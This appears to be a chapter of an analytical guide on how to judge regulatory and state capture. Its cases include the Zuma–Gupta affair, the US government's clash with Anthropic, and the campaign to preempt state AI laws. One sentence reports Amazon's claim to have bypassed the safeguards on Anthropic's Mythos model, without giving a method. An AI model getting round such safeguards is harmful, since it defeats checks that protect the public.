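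Officials' ability to check what developers tell them matters most. Suppose Tavrin tells a regulator that a proposed test would delay every release by six months. A regulator with its own engineers could run the test, find that it takes six weeks and keep the rule. A regulator without them would have to accept the figure or guess. If it dropped the test, Tavrin's claim would have changed the rule, and emails showing that Tavrin knew the true figure would be strong evidence of intent. If Tavrin had made an honest mistake, the public would be just as badly protected, but the case for capture would be much weaker.

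An observer can list the factual claims behind a rule and record who supplied each one, whether anyone without a stake checked it, and whether officials accepted it. Getting most of the claims from developers is no great concern if officials tested them and rejected some. It is a much worse sign if officials accepted every claim that lowered developers' costs and questioned only those that raised them.

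## Working out whether firms control officials or officials control firms

Officials who rely on developers for facts may still have great power over them. Suppose the chief executive of Tavrin, the invented developer, meets the technology minister every week, employs the minister's former adviser and has just won a large contract. Tavrin may control the minister's decisions. The minister may instead be using Tavrin, for example by pressing it to hand over data on the government's critics. Or the two may be trading favours. Registers of meetings, staff lists and contract records could look the same in all three cases.

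The direction of control matters because the remedies differ. If Tavrin controls the minister, stronger regulators and limits on political money may help. If the minister controls Tavrin, giving officials more power over companies could make things worse, and Tavrin needs courts that can protect it. If they are trading favours, neither has much reason to complain, so the evidence will probably have to come from someone else.

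### Captors inside and outside the state

The early studies looked for captors among firms and oligarchs, but Kaufmann notes that political scientists now also count presidents, politicians and ruling parties. Capture of the state means that outsiders turn public power to their own benefit, while capture by the state means that rulers do this themselves, and they may make firms serve them. Kaufmann's 2024 index allows for both kinds of captor, partly because he wants to learn whether capture makes a democracy more likely to slide into autocracy.

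Records of political ties often don't show whether the firm or the official is in control. Kaufmann reviews a study of more than 20,000 listed companies in which the economist Mara Faccio counted a company as connected if a top officer or large shareholder was a head of state, a minister or a member of parliament. Connected companies paid lower taxes and had more market power. But this method would count a business owner who wins a seat in parliament the same way as a minister who demands shares in a company that needs a licence.

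The side in control can also change. In the 1990s, Russia's oligarchs had more power than officials. In 2003, under President Vladimir Putin, the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, and a state oil company later took over most of his business. Other oligarchs kept their fortunes but learned to stay out of politics. A count of favours to large firms could have shown the same concentration before and after this change.

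It is more useful to ask who could refuse a demand, who could punish a refusal and who set the terms:

| Relationship | Who can refuse? | Who can punish? | Who sets the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of the state | The firm | The firm, for example by getting an official dismissed | The firm |
| Capture by the state | The rulers | The rulers, for example by cancelling a licence | The rulers, for their own benefit |
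| Exchange | Both, at a cost | Both | Both, by bargaining |
| Ordinary government | The firm, through the courts or by giving up the business | Officials, within legal limits | Public rules that cover similar firms alike |

Governments compel companies to do things every day, so a threat from an official isn't enough to show capture by the state. An observer also needs evidence that the rulers were pursuing their own interests instead of the public's.

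### The Guptas and President Zuma

Jacob Zuma was president of South Africa from 2009 to 2018. The Guptas, three brothers from India, had built a group of computer, mining and media companies there, and one of Zuma's sons held shares in several of them. In 2016 the Public Protector, an official who investigates misconduct in government, published a report on Zuma's relationship with the Guptas and recommended a judicial inquiry. Zuma tried to overturn her findings in court and lost. The chief justice, rather than Zuma, then chose Judge Raymond Zondo to lead the inquiry. The Zondo Commission heard more than 300 witnesses and finished its report in 2022.

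Much of the evidence concerned appointments. Mcebisi Jonas, then deputy finance minister, testified that one of the brothers had offered him the post of finance minister in October 2015. He refused, and the commission accepted his account. Less than two months after the offer, Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, who had resisted a nuclear power deal with Russia because he thought it far too expensive. Nene's successor, the little-known Des van Rooyen, lasted four days before an outcry forced Zuma to replace him.

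Themba Maseko ran the government's communications office, which handled official advertising. He testified that Zuma phoned him in 2010 and asked him to help the Guptas, who wanted advertising for their newspaper, the New Age. Maseko refused, and the commission found that Zuma removed him for this. Barbara Hogan, a former minister of public enterprises, described how Zuma tried to impose his own candidates as heads of Transnet, the state rail and ports company, and Eskom, the state electricity company. Zuma dismissed her in 2010. Companies linked to the Guptas later made large sums from contracts with Transnet and Eskom.

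At the tax authority, the outside firm was Bain & Company, an American consultancy. Its staff met Zuma several times before he put Tom Moyane in charge of the authority in 2014. Bain then won the contract to restructure the authority. The restructuring broke up units that dealt with large companies and illegal trade, and many experienced staff left. The commission found that Bain and Zuma had colluded, and noted that Zuma's involvement was unusually direct. Bain has denied knowingly supporting state capture.

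The prosecuting authority failed to act against some of the companies involved. Around 2010, investigators gave it a report on Bosasa, which ran prison services, but prosecutors brought no charges until 2019. A former Bosasa executive testified that the company had paid Zuma every month and hoped to influence his choice of chief prosecutor. Zuma denied corruption and said the commission was meant to end his political career.

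Several signs were visible before the commission's first hearing in 2018:

- In December 2010 the New Age named the next head of Transnet, about two months before the government announced his appointment.
- In 2013 a jet carrying guests to a Gupta family wedding landed at an air force base.
- Maseko and Jonas both spoke publicly in 2016 about the pressure on them.
- Phone records in the Public Protector's report placed van Rooyen near the Guptas' home at least seven times, including the day before he became finance minister.

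Some of these signs are weak on their own, since a newspaper may have a good source. Together they suggest that a private family knew about public appointments before they were announced, and perhaps helped to make them.

The best evidence of who controlled whom is what happened to officials who refused. Maseko turned down the Guptas, a private family, and lost his post, so the family had power over officials below the president. But the Guptas couldn't dismiss anyone themselves and relied on Zuma to do it. When his party replaced him as its leader in December 2017, the family lost its protection within weeks, and the brothers left the country.

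The commission concluded that Zuma would do whatever the Guptas wanted, which describes capture of the state. But he could have ended the arrangement at any time, and his son was profiting from it, so the relationship also looks like an exchange. Other evidence fits capture by the state. Witnesses said that the State Security Agency, the country's intelligence service, gave Zuma cash and worked against his rivals in the ruling party. This served him whether or not any firm benefited. These relationships can coexist in one government, so an observer should establish the direction of control separately for each decision.

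### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of its Claude models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

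Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he formally designated it a supply chain risk the following week.

Hegseth had made the designation under two separate laws, and two courts have since reached different conclusions about it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation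 claim and thought it reasonable to fear that an over-restricted model might shut down during an operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

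Both parties could refuse a deal. Anthropic turned down the terms and offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin accepted that the department was free to choose one. But only the government could punish the other side, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The government also set the terms. In a January memorandum, Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract the department signed.

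Other developers responded differently. According to an article on the legal website Lawfare, xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions. OpenAI announced its own agreement the day after Anthropic's designation and said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The article points out that the published limit on weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and that Hegseth can change the policy.

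Hegseth, by contrast, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, in effect charging that a firm wanted control over the state. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a pro-Trump policy institute, argues more carefully that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A military that depended on one model might have to accept its developer's conditions as if they were law. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its conditions or shutting down a model once the military had it.

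The government had the upper hand over Anthropic but still needed the company to some degree. The military was already using its models, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power. On 4 March, after the formal designation, the department's chief negotiator wrote to the company that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

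Whether this was capture by the state depends mostly on why the government acted. If Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of a critic is right, they used public power for a political purpose of their own. If the appeals court's majority is right, they made a harsh but ordinary decision about a supplier. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that 17 former officials from both parties warned the court that its ruling threatens all defence contractors.

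### Pressure that starts with another company

In June 2026 the government used export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) cites a report that the White House acted after an urgent warning from Amazon, which said it had bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

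Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hold it back. It may also have been reporting a danger in good faith. An observer would want to see Amazon's report, and to know whether officials tested its claims before acting and whether they treated similar flaws in other companies' models the same way.

Pressure on a firm could even give it what it wants. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argues that the rushed ban could lead to mandatory government approval of new models, which Anthropic had long favoured. That is a guess about the future, and it doesn't suggest that Anthropic arranged the ban.

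### The trade commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

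A company can't ignore such a demand, but it can ask the commission to narrow it, and the commission needs a court order to enforce it. The commission decides what to investigate, but Congress set the rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which covers nearly every industry. Formally, this is the closest of the American cases to ordinary government. The investigation is also harder to see as more punishment for Anthropic's refusal, because OpenAI received a subpoena despite its agreement with the Defense Department.

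Some doubt remains because in 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, who would have been the most likely to object publicly to a politically motivated investigation. The subpoenas also don't show that either company broke the law, or that the commission will act if it finds that one did.

### The security agency's request

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, makes and breaks codes for the US government. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research for fear that AI could soon break the encryption that protects the internet. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the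 request at the time.

VandeHei (2026) traces the discussions to the summer in an Axios report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause, but it is unclear whether they all did. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings but didn't announce a pause.

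The reports describe a request rather than an order, so the companies may have been legally free to refuse. But the agency's parent department had already shown what could happen to a company that refused. The agency proposed the terms, but the companies controlled much of the information. Officials had learned of the progress from them. Each side therefore had some power over the other, though only the government could impose legal penalties.

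The request may well have been justified, since the public has an interest in keeping its bank accounts and medical records secure, but outsiders can't check. VandeHei likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If the agency later allowed only the existing developers' teams to do this research, a security measure would also protect those developers from new competitors. To tell whether that had happened, an observer would need to know which companies had asked to take part and why the agency had turned any of them away.

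### What pressure on a firm can and can't show

A government can be hard on one company while captured by another. In 2016, after South Africa's main banks had closed the Guptas' accounts, ministers pressured the banks on behalf of the Guptas' better-connected business. An observer who saw only the confrontation might have thought the government was standing up to big business. In the American cases, the observer should therefore ask whether competitors gained from the pressure on Anthropic and whether they had asked for it. OpenAI and xAI may have gained military work, but this doesn't show that either asked for the designation.

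A government also consists of many bodies, so a company that loses a public dispute with one can still win less visible disputes with others. The Defense Department could exclude Anthropic while a congressional committee adopted a clause that Anthropic had written, or while another agency exempted every developer from a safety duty.

Officials can be tough on a company without being independent. An independent regulator applies a published standard to similar firms, gives reasons that a court can review, and chooses a penalty that fits the violation. The clearest evidence may come when officials drop a case. This looks like oversight if the company has fixed the safety problem they identified. It looks like state control or an exchange of favours if the problem remains but the company has stopped criticising the officials or has funded their allies.

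## Reaching a verdict: the campaign to override US state AI laws

An observer who has checked drafts, contracts, donations, job moves and official threats will usually have evidence that points both ways, as with the campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Several of the largest technology companies have supported preemption, and President Trump has made it his policy. But the Senate rejected one version by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, and Anthropic opposed that version too. To reach a verdict, the observer has to weigh all the evidence together without letting the most striking item decide the question.

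### What a national index can show

One way to combine evidence is to build an index. Kaufmann made his State Capture Index from 19 variables for 172 countries, covering 1996 to 2022, and grouped them into three components:

- captured rule of law, which covers corruption in the legislature, courts, executive and media, and the independence of the highest court;
- captured access and policy, which includes how far wealth brings political power, whether campaigns disclose donations, and how widely leaders consult;
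- the enabling environment, which gives equal weight to the quality of government and to the share of income and wealth that the richest 1% and 0.1% hold.

Kaufmann ranked the countries on each component from 0 (least capture) to 100 (most) and averaged the three ranks. A country with ranks of 20, 50 and 65 would score 45.

The American score rose substantially after 1996, with a sharp upturn from 2017, and had begun to fall by the end of the period. It caught up with Chile's score, which had started higher. In a companion article, Kaufmann names the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary as countries where measured capture exceeds conventional corruption by a particularly wide margin.

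This is a reason for concern about American politics, but it can't show whether anyone captured a particular AI policy. The index ends in 2022, more than two years before the preemption campaign reached Congress. Each figure is a three-year average, and Kaufmann considers differences of less than 5 to 8 points immaterial. None of the 19 variables concerns AI, so developers could write an entire federal AI law without changing the score. But a stock-market boom could raise it, because inequality accounts for about a sixth of the index. At most, the index could help an observer decide how suspicious to be before looking at the evidence on AI.

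### Measuring states and industries

Most American AI laws come from the states. A 2021 study by McCann and co-authors, which Kaufmann summarises, uses 58 indicators from 2010 to 2020 to estimate how exposed each state's executive, legislature and courts were to capture by its dominant industries. The indicators cover campaign finance, lobbying, the size of industries, ethics rules and transparency.

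A state with weak ethics rules and one huge employer is at greater risk of capture, but its legislators may still be independent. Comparing states' risk of capture bears directly on preemption. If a few states are easy to capture, moving decisions to Washington might protect the public from those states' decisions, but it would also mean that a developer had to win over one Congress instead of fifty legislatures.

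The Center for the Study of Democracy, a Bulgarian research institute, looks for state capture in individual industries. *State Capture Deconstructed* (Galev, Gerganov and Todorov, 2021) applies the center's method to construction, fuel wholesaling and medicine wholesaling in Bulgaria, Italy, Romania and Spain. Experts rated each industry for signs such as monopoly, laws that favour particular companies and selective enforcement. Software searched procurement records for red flags, such as very new companies often winning tenders. The researchers also examined whether public institutions had anti-corruption rules, and whether they applied and enforced them.

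In all four countries, the estimated risk was higher in these industries than in the country as a whole. According to eCrime's *State Capture Assessment on Sectoral Level*, a conference report from a research group in Italy, general pressure towards monopoly was strongest in Bulgaria, while Spain and Romania scored worst on the capture of anti-monopoly laws. A single national score would hide these differences in the kind of risk. But the ratings depend heavily on expert opinion, and experts may rate an industry as riskier because it has a bad reputation.

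Galev and colleagues regard one red flag as weak evidence and several together as a serious concern. That is reasonable only if the flags are separate pieces of evidence. A minister who rushes one tender may set a short deadline, skip consultation and receive a single bid, which would raise three flags for one decision. Some flags are also much more informative than others, so counting them isn't enough.

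### Weighing evidence by its likelihood

A sign is evidence of capture only if it is more common under capture than under ordinary lobbying. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. For example, if officials hide the drafting in 40% of captured decisions and 10% of decisions with ordinary lobbying, the ratio is 4. A sign with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two, and a sign with a ratio below 1 is evidence against capture.

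The observer starts with the odds of capture before seeing the evidence, then multiplies them by each ratio in turn. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Evidence | Frequency under capture | Frequency under lobbying | Ratio | Odds of capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 3, or 0.33 to 1 |
| Heavy spending | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.40 to 1 |
| Hidden drafting | 40% | 10% | 4 | 1.60 to 1 |
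| Benefits confined to a few firms | 60% | 20% | 3 | 4.80 to 1 |
| A lost open vote | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 1.92 to 1 |

Odds of 1.92 to 1 are a probability of 1.92 ÷ 2.92, or about 66%. Heavy spending barely changes the result, because large companies spend heavily on lobbying whether or not they capture anything. The lost vote has a much larger effect, lowering the probability from 83% to about 66%.

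Treating related signs as independent inflates the result. Suppose the observer also learns that officials left the drafting meeting out of their public diaries, and multiplies the odds by 4 again. They jump to 7.68 to 1, or 88%. But officials who hide a draft usually hide the meeting too, so the second discovery adds little. The observer should ask how often officials hide the meeting when they have already hidden the draft. If they do so in 90% of captured decisions and 75% of the others, the correct ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 70%. Similarly, a donation to a super PAC, the advertisements it pays for and a newspaper investigation of both are largely one piece of evidence.

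The starting odds matter too. An observer who began at 1 to 9 would reach only 39% on the evidence in the table. Missing evidence usually changes the odds only slightly. If incriminating emails come to light in 10% of captured decisions and 1% of others, their absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91.

Nobody has a collection of AI decisions known to be captured or not, so any ratio assigned to a real case would be a guess. The method is still useful because it makes an observer ask how often a suspicious fact would turn up without capture, and because two people who disagree can find the ratio they disagree about. It doesn't replace the five questions in the test for lawful capture, because a campaign that changed no rule has captured nothing, however high the calculated odds.

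### The campaign from 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 Republicans on a House committee added a clause to their party's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. He and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including ones on child safety, but Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted for removal once they knew they had lost, so the margin exaggerates the opposition.

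Supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he ordered the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds.

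A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration has no power to preempt the states. But the federal government can sue a state, or attach conditions to grants where Congress has allowed it, and the state may back down before a court rules.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act, which it passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the 2024 act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the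 replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new law relies on notices to the people affected, and EPIC says it removes many important safety and testing requirements.

Congress has meanwhile moved towards narrower proposals. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

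Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would keep a state law in force if it protected people better than the federal one.

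By the end of November 2026 the campaign had produced no federal statute. Neither the task force nor the Federal Trade Commission's legal theory had led to a court ruling, and the next House will have a Democratic majority.

### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a model once and offers it in every state. If California requires a change to the model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they never voted for California's legislators. Fifty sets of definitions and deadlines could add a lot of legal work without making anyone safer, and the cost would be hardest on small companies. Federal agencies also have more classified information about foreign threats than any state does. Congress has overridden many state rules on aircraft safety and medical devices for similar reasons.

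In those industries, however, Congress gave a federal agency the job of setting safety standards. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal duties. The burden on small companies is also a weak argument against state frontier-model laws, whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is a better argument against laws like Colorado's original act, which covered a much wider range of businesses.

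Opponents of preemption add that states have acted because Congress hasn't, and that different laws let everyone see which rules work. Both sides' positions are reasonable, and a senator could hold either one without being lobbied.

### Did the campaign change any rules?

The moratorium never became law, so it changed nothing. The executive order changed federal policy and created a team of lawyers to carry out that policy. The Federal Trade Commission's statement and the bills are still proposals.

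Colorado is the clearest case of a state changing its law. xAI sued, the federal government also sued, and the state then replaced the law. But a lawsuit is conducted in the open, and the state can answer every argument, so xAI's part in it is very different from slipping a clause into a draft. The larger effect may be on states that quietly dropped a bill because they feared being sued or losing broadband money. To look for this effect, an observer could measure how the number and strength of AI bills changed after December 2025, and compare states that had a lot of broadband money at risk with states that had little.

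### Who had access to the decision?

Parts of the process were closed. The House committee published the moratorium two days before it began debating and voting on it. The clause was part of a bill more than a thousand pages long, and at least one Republican who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium. The White House wrote the executive order privately, as administrations usually do. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then its AI adviser, championed the order while holding ethics waivers for his technology investments.

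The complaint about Leading the Future's Delaware corporations is also relevant to access. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), it alleges that two of the network's super PACs each sent more than 90% of their spending to two such corporations. The allegation is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it first appears, because voters could still see who the network's main donors were.

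Opponents had chances to see the proposals and object. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and the Senate voted in public. Newspapers published a leaked draft of the executive order before it came out. The trade commission invited comments, and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft before introducing a bill.

Developers were also divided. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House to support federal preemption. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged senators to keep the ten-year moratorium, according to press reports at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called it far too blunt. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First Action, a group Anthropic funds, has more recently run advertisements for Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race that cite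 his apparent opposition to preemption.

This disagreement may not last. Anthropic also says it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws if the standard is strong enough, so a bill could still unite the large developers against state officials and consumer groups.

### Who gains and who pays?

The 2025 moratorium would have saved money for employers, banks and insurers as well as AI developers, because it covered state laws on hiring software and many other uses of AI. The FRONTIER Act would help fewer companies, because it would limit only what states can require of developers. The handful of firms covered by the California and New York laws on frontier models have the most to gain.

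Whether the public loses depends on what replaces the state laws. The June draft would have ordered regular audits of four named developers, while California's law requires no outside audit, so the draft is hard to call a gift to the industry. An industry that controlled the drafting would probably have left the audits out, so under the likelihood method they count as evidence against capture. However, the draft would also have kept states from responding for three years to new dangers from the way developers built their models.

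The executive order offers no such exchange. It attacks state protections now and leaves Congress to write the federal standard later. Observers who equate the public interest with the stated purpose of the state laws will see a clear loss, while those who think the laws slow useful technology will see a gain. The charge of capture is therefore partly a disagreement about policy.

### Would officials have done the same anyway?

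In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that developers who voluntarily cooperated with the federal government get relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. Two months later, the House committee wrote a clause that gave developers that relief without requiring them to cooperate. It is hard to tell whether the companies prompted the clause. The timing fits that theory, but the text doesn't closely match OpenAI's proposal.

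The idea had another source. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024. Cruz had long argued that the United States should regulate AI lightly, as it did the early internet. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office and has often presented AI as a race with China. Cruz and Trump probably needed little persuasion.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026) accuses a small group of billionaire technology executives of flooding elections with money to push preemption. The filings support the claim about their aims, but the timing limits how much influence the money could have had. Leading the Future didn't exist when the House passed the moratorium, and Trump signed his order before the network had spent most of its money. The hope of future donations might have influenced some politicians, but that would be very hard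 to prove.

Governor Polis expressed doubts about Colorado's 2024 act on the day he signed it and asked the legislature to revise it. Legislators had already postponed the act once before xAI sued. The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite or made it weaker, but some revision was likely without them.

### How hard would it be to reverse?

Preemption takes power away from another authority, so every version of it does some damage to the means of correcting a mistake. The amount varies a great deal:

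| Measure | What states could still do | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Enforce general laws and a few exempt kinds of AI law | After ten years, or if Congress repealed it |
| Executive Order 14365 | Pass and enforce any law, at the risk of a lawsuit or lost funds | Any president could revoke it |
| June 2026 draft | Regulate how people use AI, but not how developers build it | After three years |
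| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Regulate developers outside the three listed areas | If Congress repealed it |
| FRONTIER Act with a federal floor | Pass stricter rules than the federal ones | If Congress repealed it |

The executive order is easy to revoke, but a court victory for the task force could outlast it. A ruling that the Constitution or an existing federal statute blocks certain state laws would bind later governments. A state that had given up a law to keep its broadband money would also have to pass it again.

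A federal floor does the least damage, but it would create disputes over which laws are more protective. For example, someone would have to decide whether a state law that requires faster reports but sets lower fines is more protective than the federal one. If the bill gave that decision to an agency close to the developers, the developers might win from the agency what they had lost in Congress.

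### The verdict

The evidence doesn't support a single verdict on the whole campaign. The grades below are in words because any percentages would rest on invented ratios.

| Decision | Verdict, December 2026 | New fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Not capture: the attempt failed | None, since the clause never took effect |
| Executive Order 14365 | Capture possible but unproven | Proof that a developer wrote or widened the order |
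| Colorado's new law | Probably ordinary politics | Proof that a private demand made officials drop the testing duties |
| Trade commission's statement | Too early to judge | A final text that follows one company's private request |
| FRONTIER Act | Ordinary lobbying so far | A late, secret clause that blocks stronger state laws |

The executive order deserves the most suspicion. Officials wrote it in private five months after the Senate had refused the same policy, and an adviser with ties to the industry promoted it. It also benefits developers and requires nothing of them. Yet a president who believed in deregulation and had just lost in Congress might well have signed it with no company involved. The White House drafts, with the comments that outsiders sent on them, would be better evidence than any further count of donations. If early drafts were narrow and officials widened them after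 a developer's request, the case for capture would be strong. If the text was complete before any company saw it, the order would look like a controversial policy that happened to suit the industry.

The evidence on the bills clearly favours ordinary lobbying. Congress has rejected preemption several times, the proposals have become narrower, and their sponsors have had to offer audits or a federal floor to win votes. If companies controlled the process, sponsors would have little need to make such concessions.

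### How California and New York passed their laws

Developers have lobbied just as hard over the state laws themselves and won changes to them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on powerful AI models, after the industry strongly opposed it. He then asked a group of academic experts to advise on a replacement. Their report favoured transparency and more outside assessment. The legislature drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

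The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a much weaker version with its sponsors. She signed the bill in December, days after Trump's executive order, and the legislature approved the changes in 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Much the same |
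| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What the amendments removed | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | A ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $30 million |

Companies therefore influenced the text of both laws and saved money, and the public lost some protection compared with the earlier drafts. Dropping the audits is particularly hard to justify with the expert report, since the experts had wanted more outside scrutiny. But neither state had safety rules written for frontier models before these laws passed, so the laws also left the public better protected than before.

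California's process was more open than New York's. Legislators published the amended bill and voted on it, while Anthropic endorsed it and other developers and their trade groups argued against it. In New York, the decisive bargaining was private, between the governor's office and the bill's sponsors. At one point Governor Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with California's. Such bargaining is normal in New York, but it makes the companies' influence harder to trace. Records of whom her staff met that autumn would show whether opponents of the changes had an equal hearing.

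These laws exempt start-ups below the revenue threshold from most duties, so the charge that incumbents wanted the laws in order to shut out rivals is weak.

On this evidence both laws look like the product of ordinary lobbying, mainly because the legislatures kept the power to amend them. California could restore the audits next year if the published safety plans turned out to be worthless. The FRONTIER Act could end that option, since it would forbid new state duties in three areas, including outside auditing. A concession that developers won in an open contest would then become much harder to reverse, unless Congress adopts the floor that Trahan has proposed.

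## Political and outside checks that reduced capture

The fights over state AI laws stayed close to ordinary lobbying largely because governors, attorneys general, opposition parties and rival developers could all take part. Capture was also generally lower in the post-communist countries where power was more widely shared. Showing that any one check caused the difference is harder, because countries with one check usually had several.

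### Civil liberties and changes of government

In 2000 Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could lower a country's capture index by 15 to 30 percentage points. That is a large effect, since only 25 points separated Russia from Hungary. Hellman and Kaufmann add that capture was lower in countries with more civil liberties, even among those at the same stage of economic reform, so the link wasn't just a result of freer markets.

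The estimate is a correlation across 22 countries. Captors may have restricted the press to protect themselves, which would produce the same pattern. More freedom also does not always go with less capture, since Belarus and Uzbekistan had few liberties but very low capture scores. Campos and Coricelli (2013) suggest that business elites may be strongest under partial democracy, because a full democracy is accountable to the whole population and the rulers of an autocracy may be more powerful than the firms.

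Halfway economic reform carries a similar danger. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that the early winners from market reforms opposed further reform more seriously than the losers did. Economists had expected the reforms to hurt people before helping them, and had advised shielding reforming governments from voters for fear that the losers would vote them out. The early winners included managers of state firms, who could buy oil at subsidised domestic prices and sell it abroad at world prices. They welcomed free trade but had every reason to block free prices at home, which would have ended their profit. Countries could get stuck at this stage, which benefited a few people at the expense of almost everyone else.

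| Group of countries | Average changes of chief executive to 1995 | Average fall in output from 1989 | Rise in income inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | Just over 3.5 | 19.4% | 18% |
| High intermediate | Just over 3.5 | 35.2% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 1 or fewer | 43% | 53% |
| Slow reformers | 1 or fewer | 28.3% | 30% |

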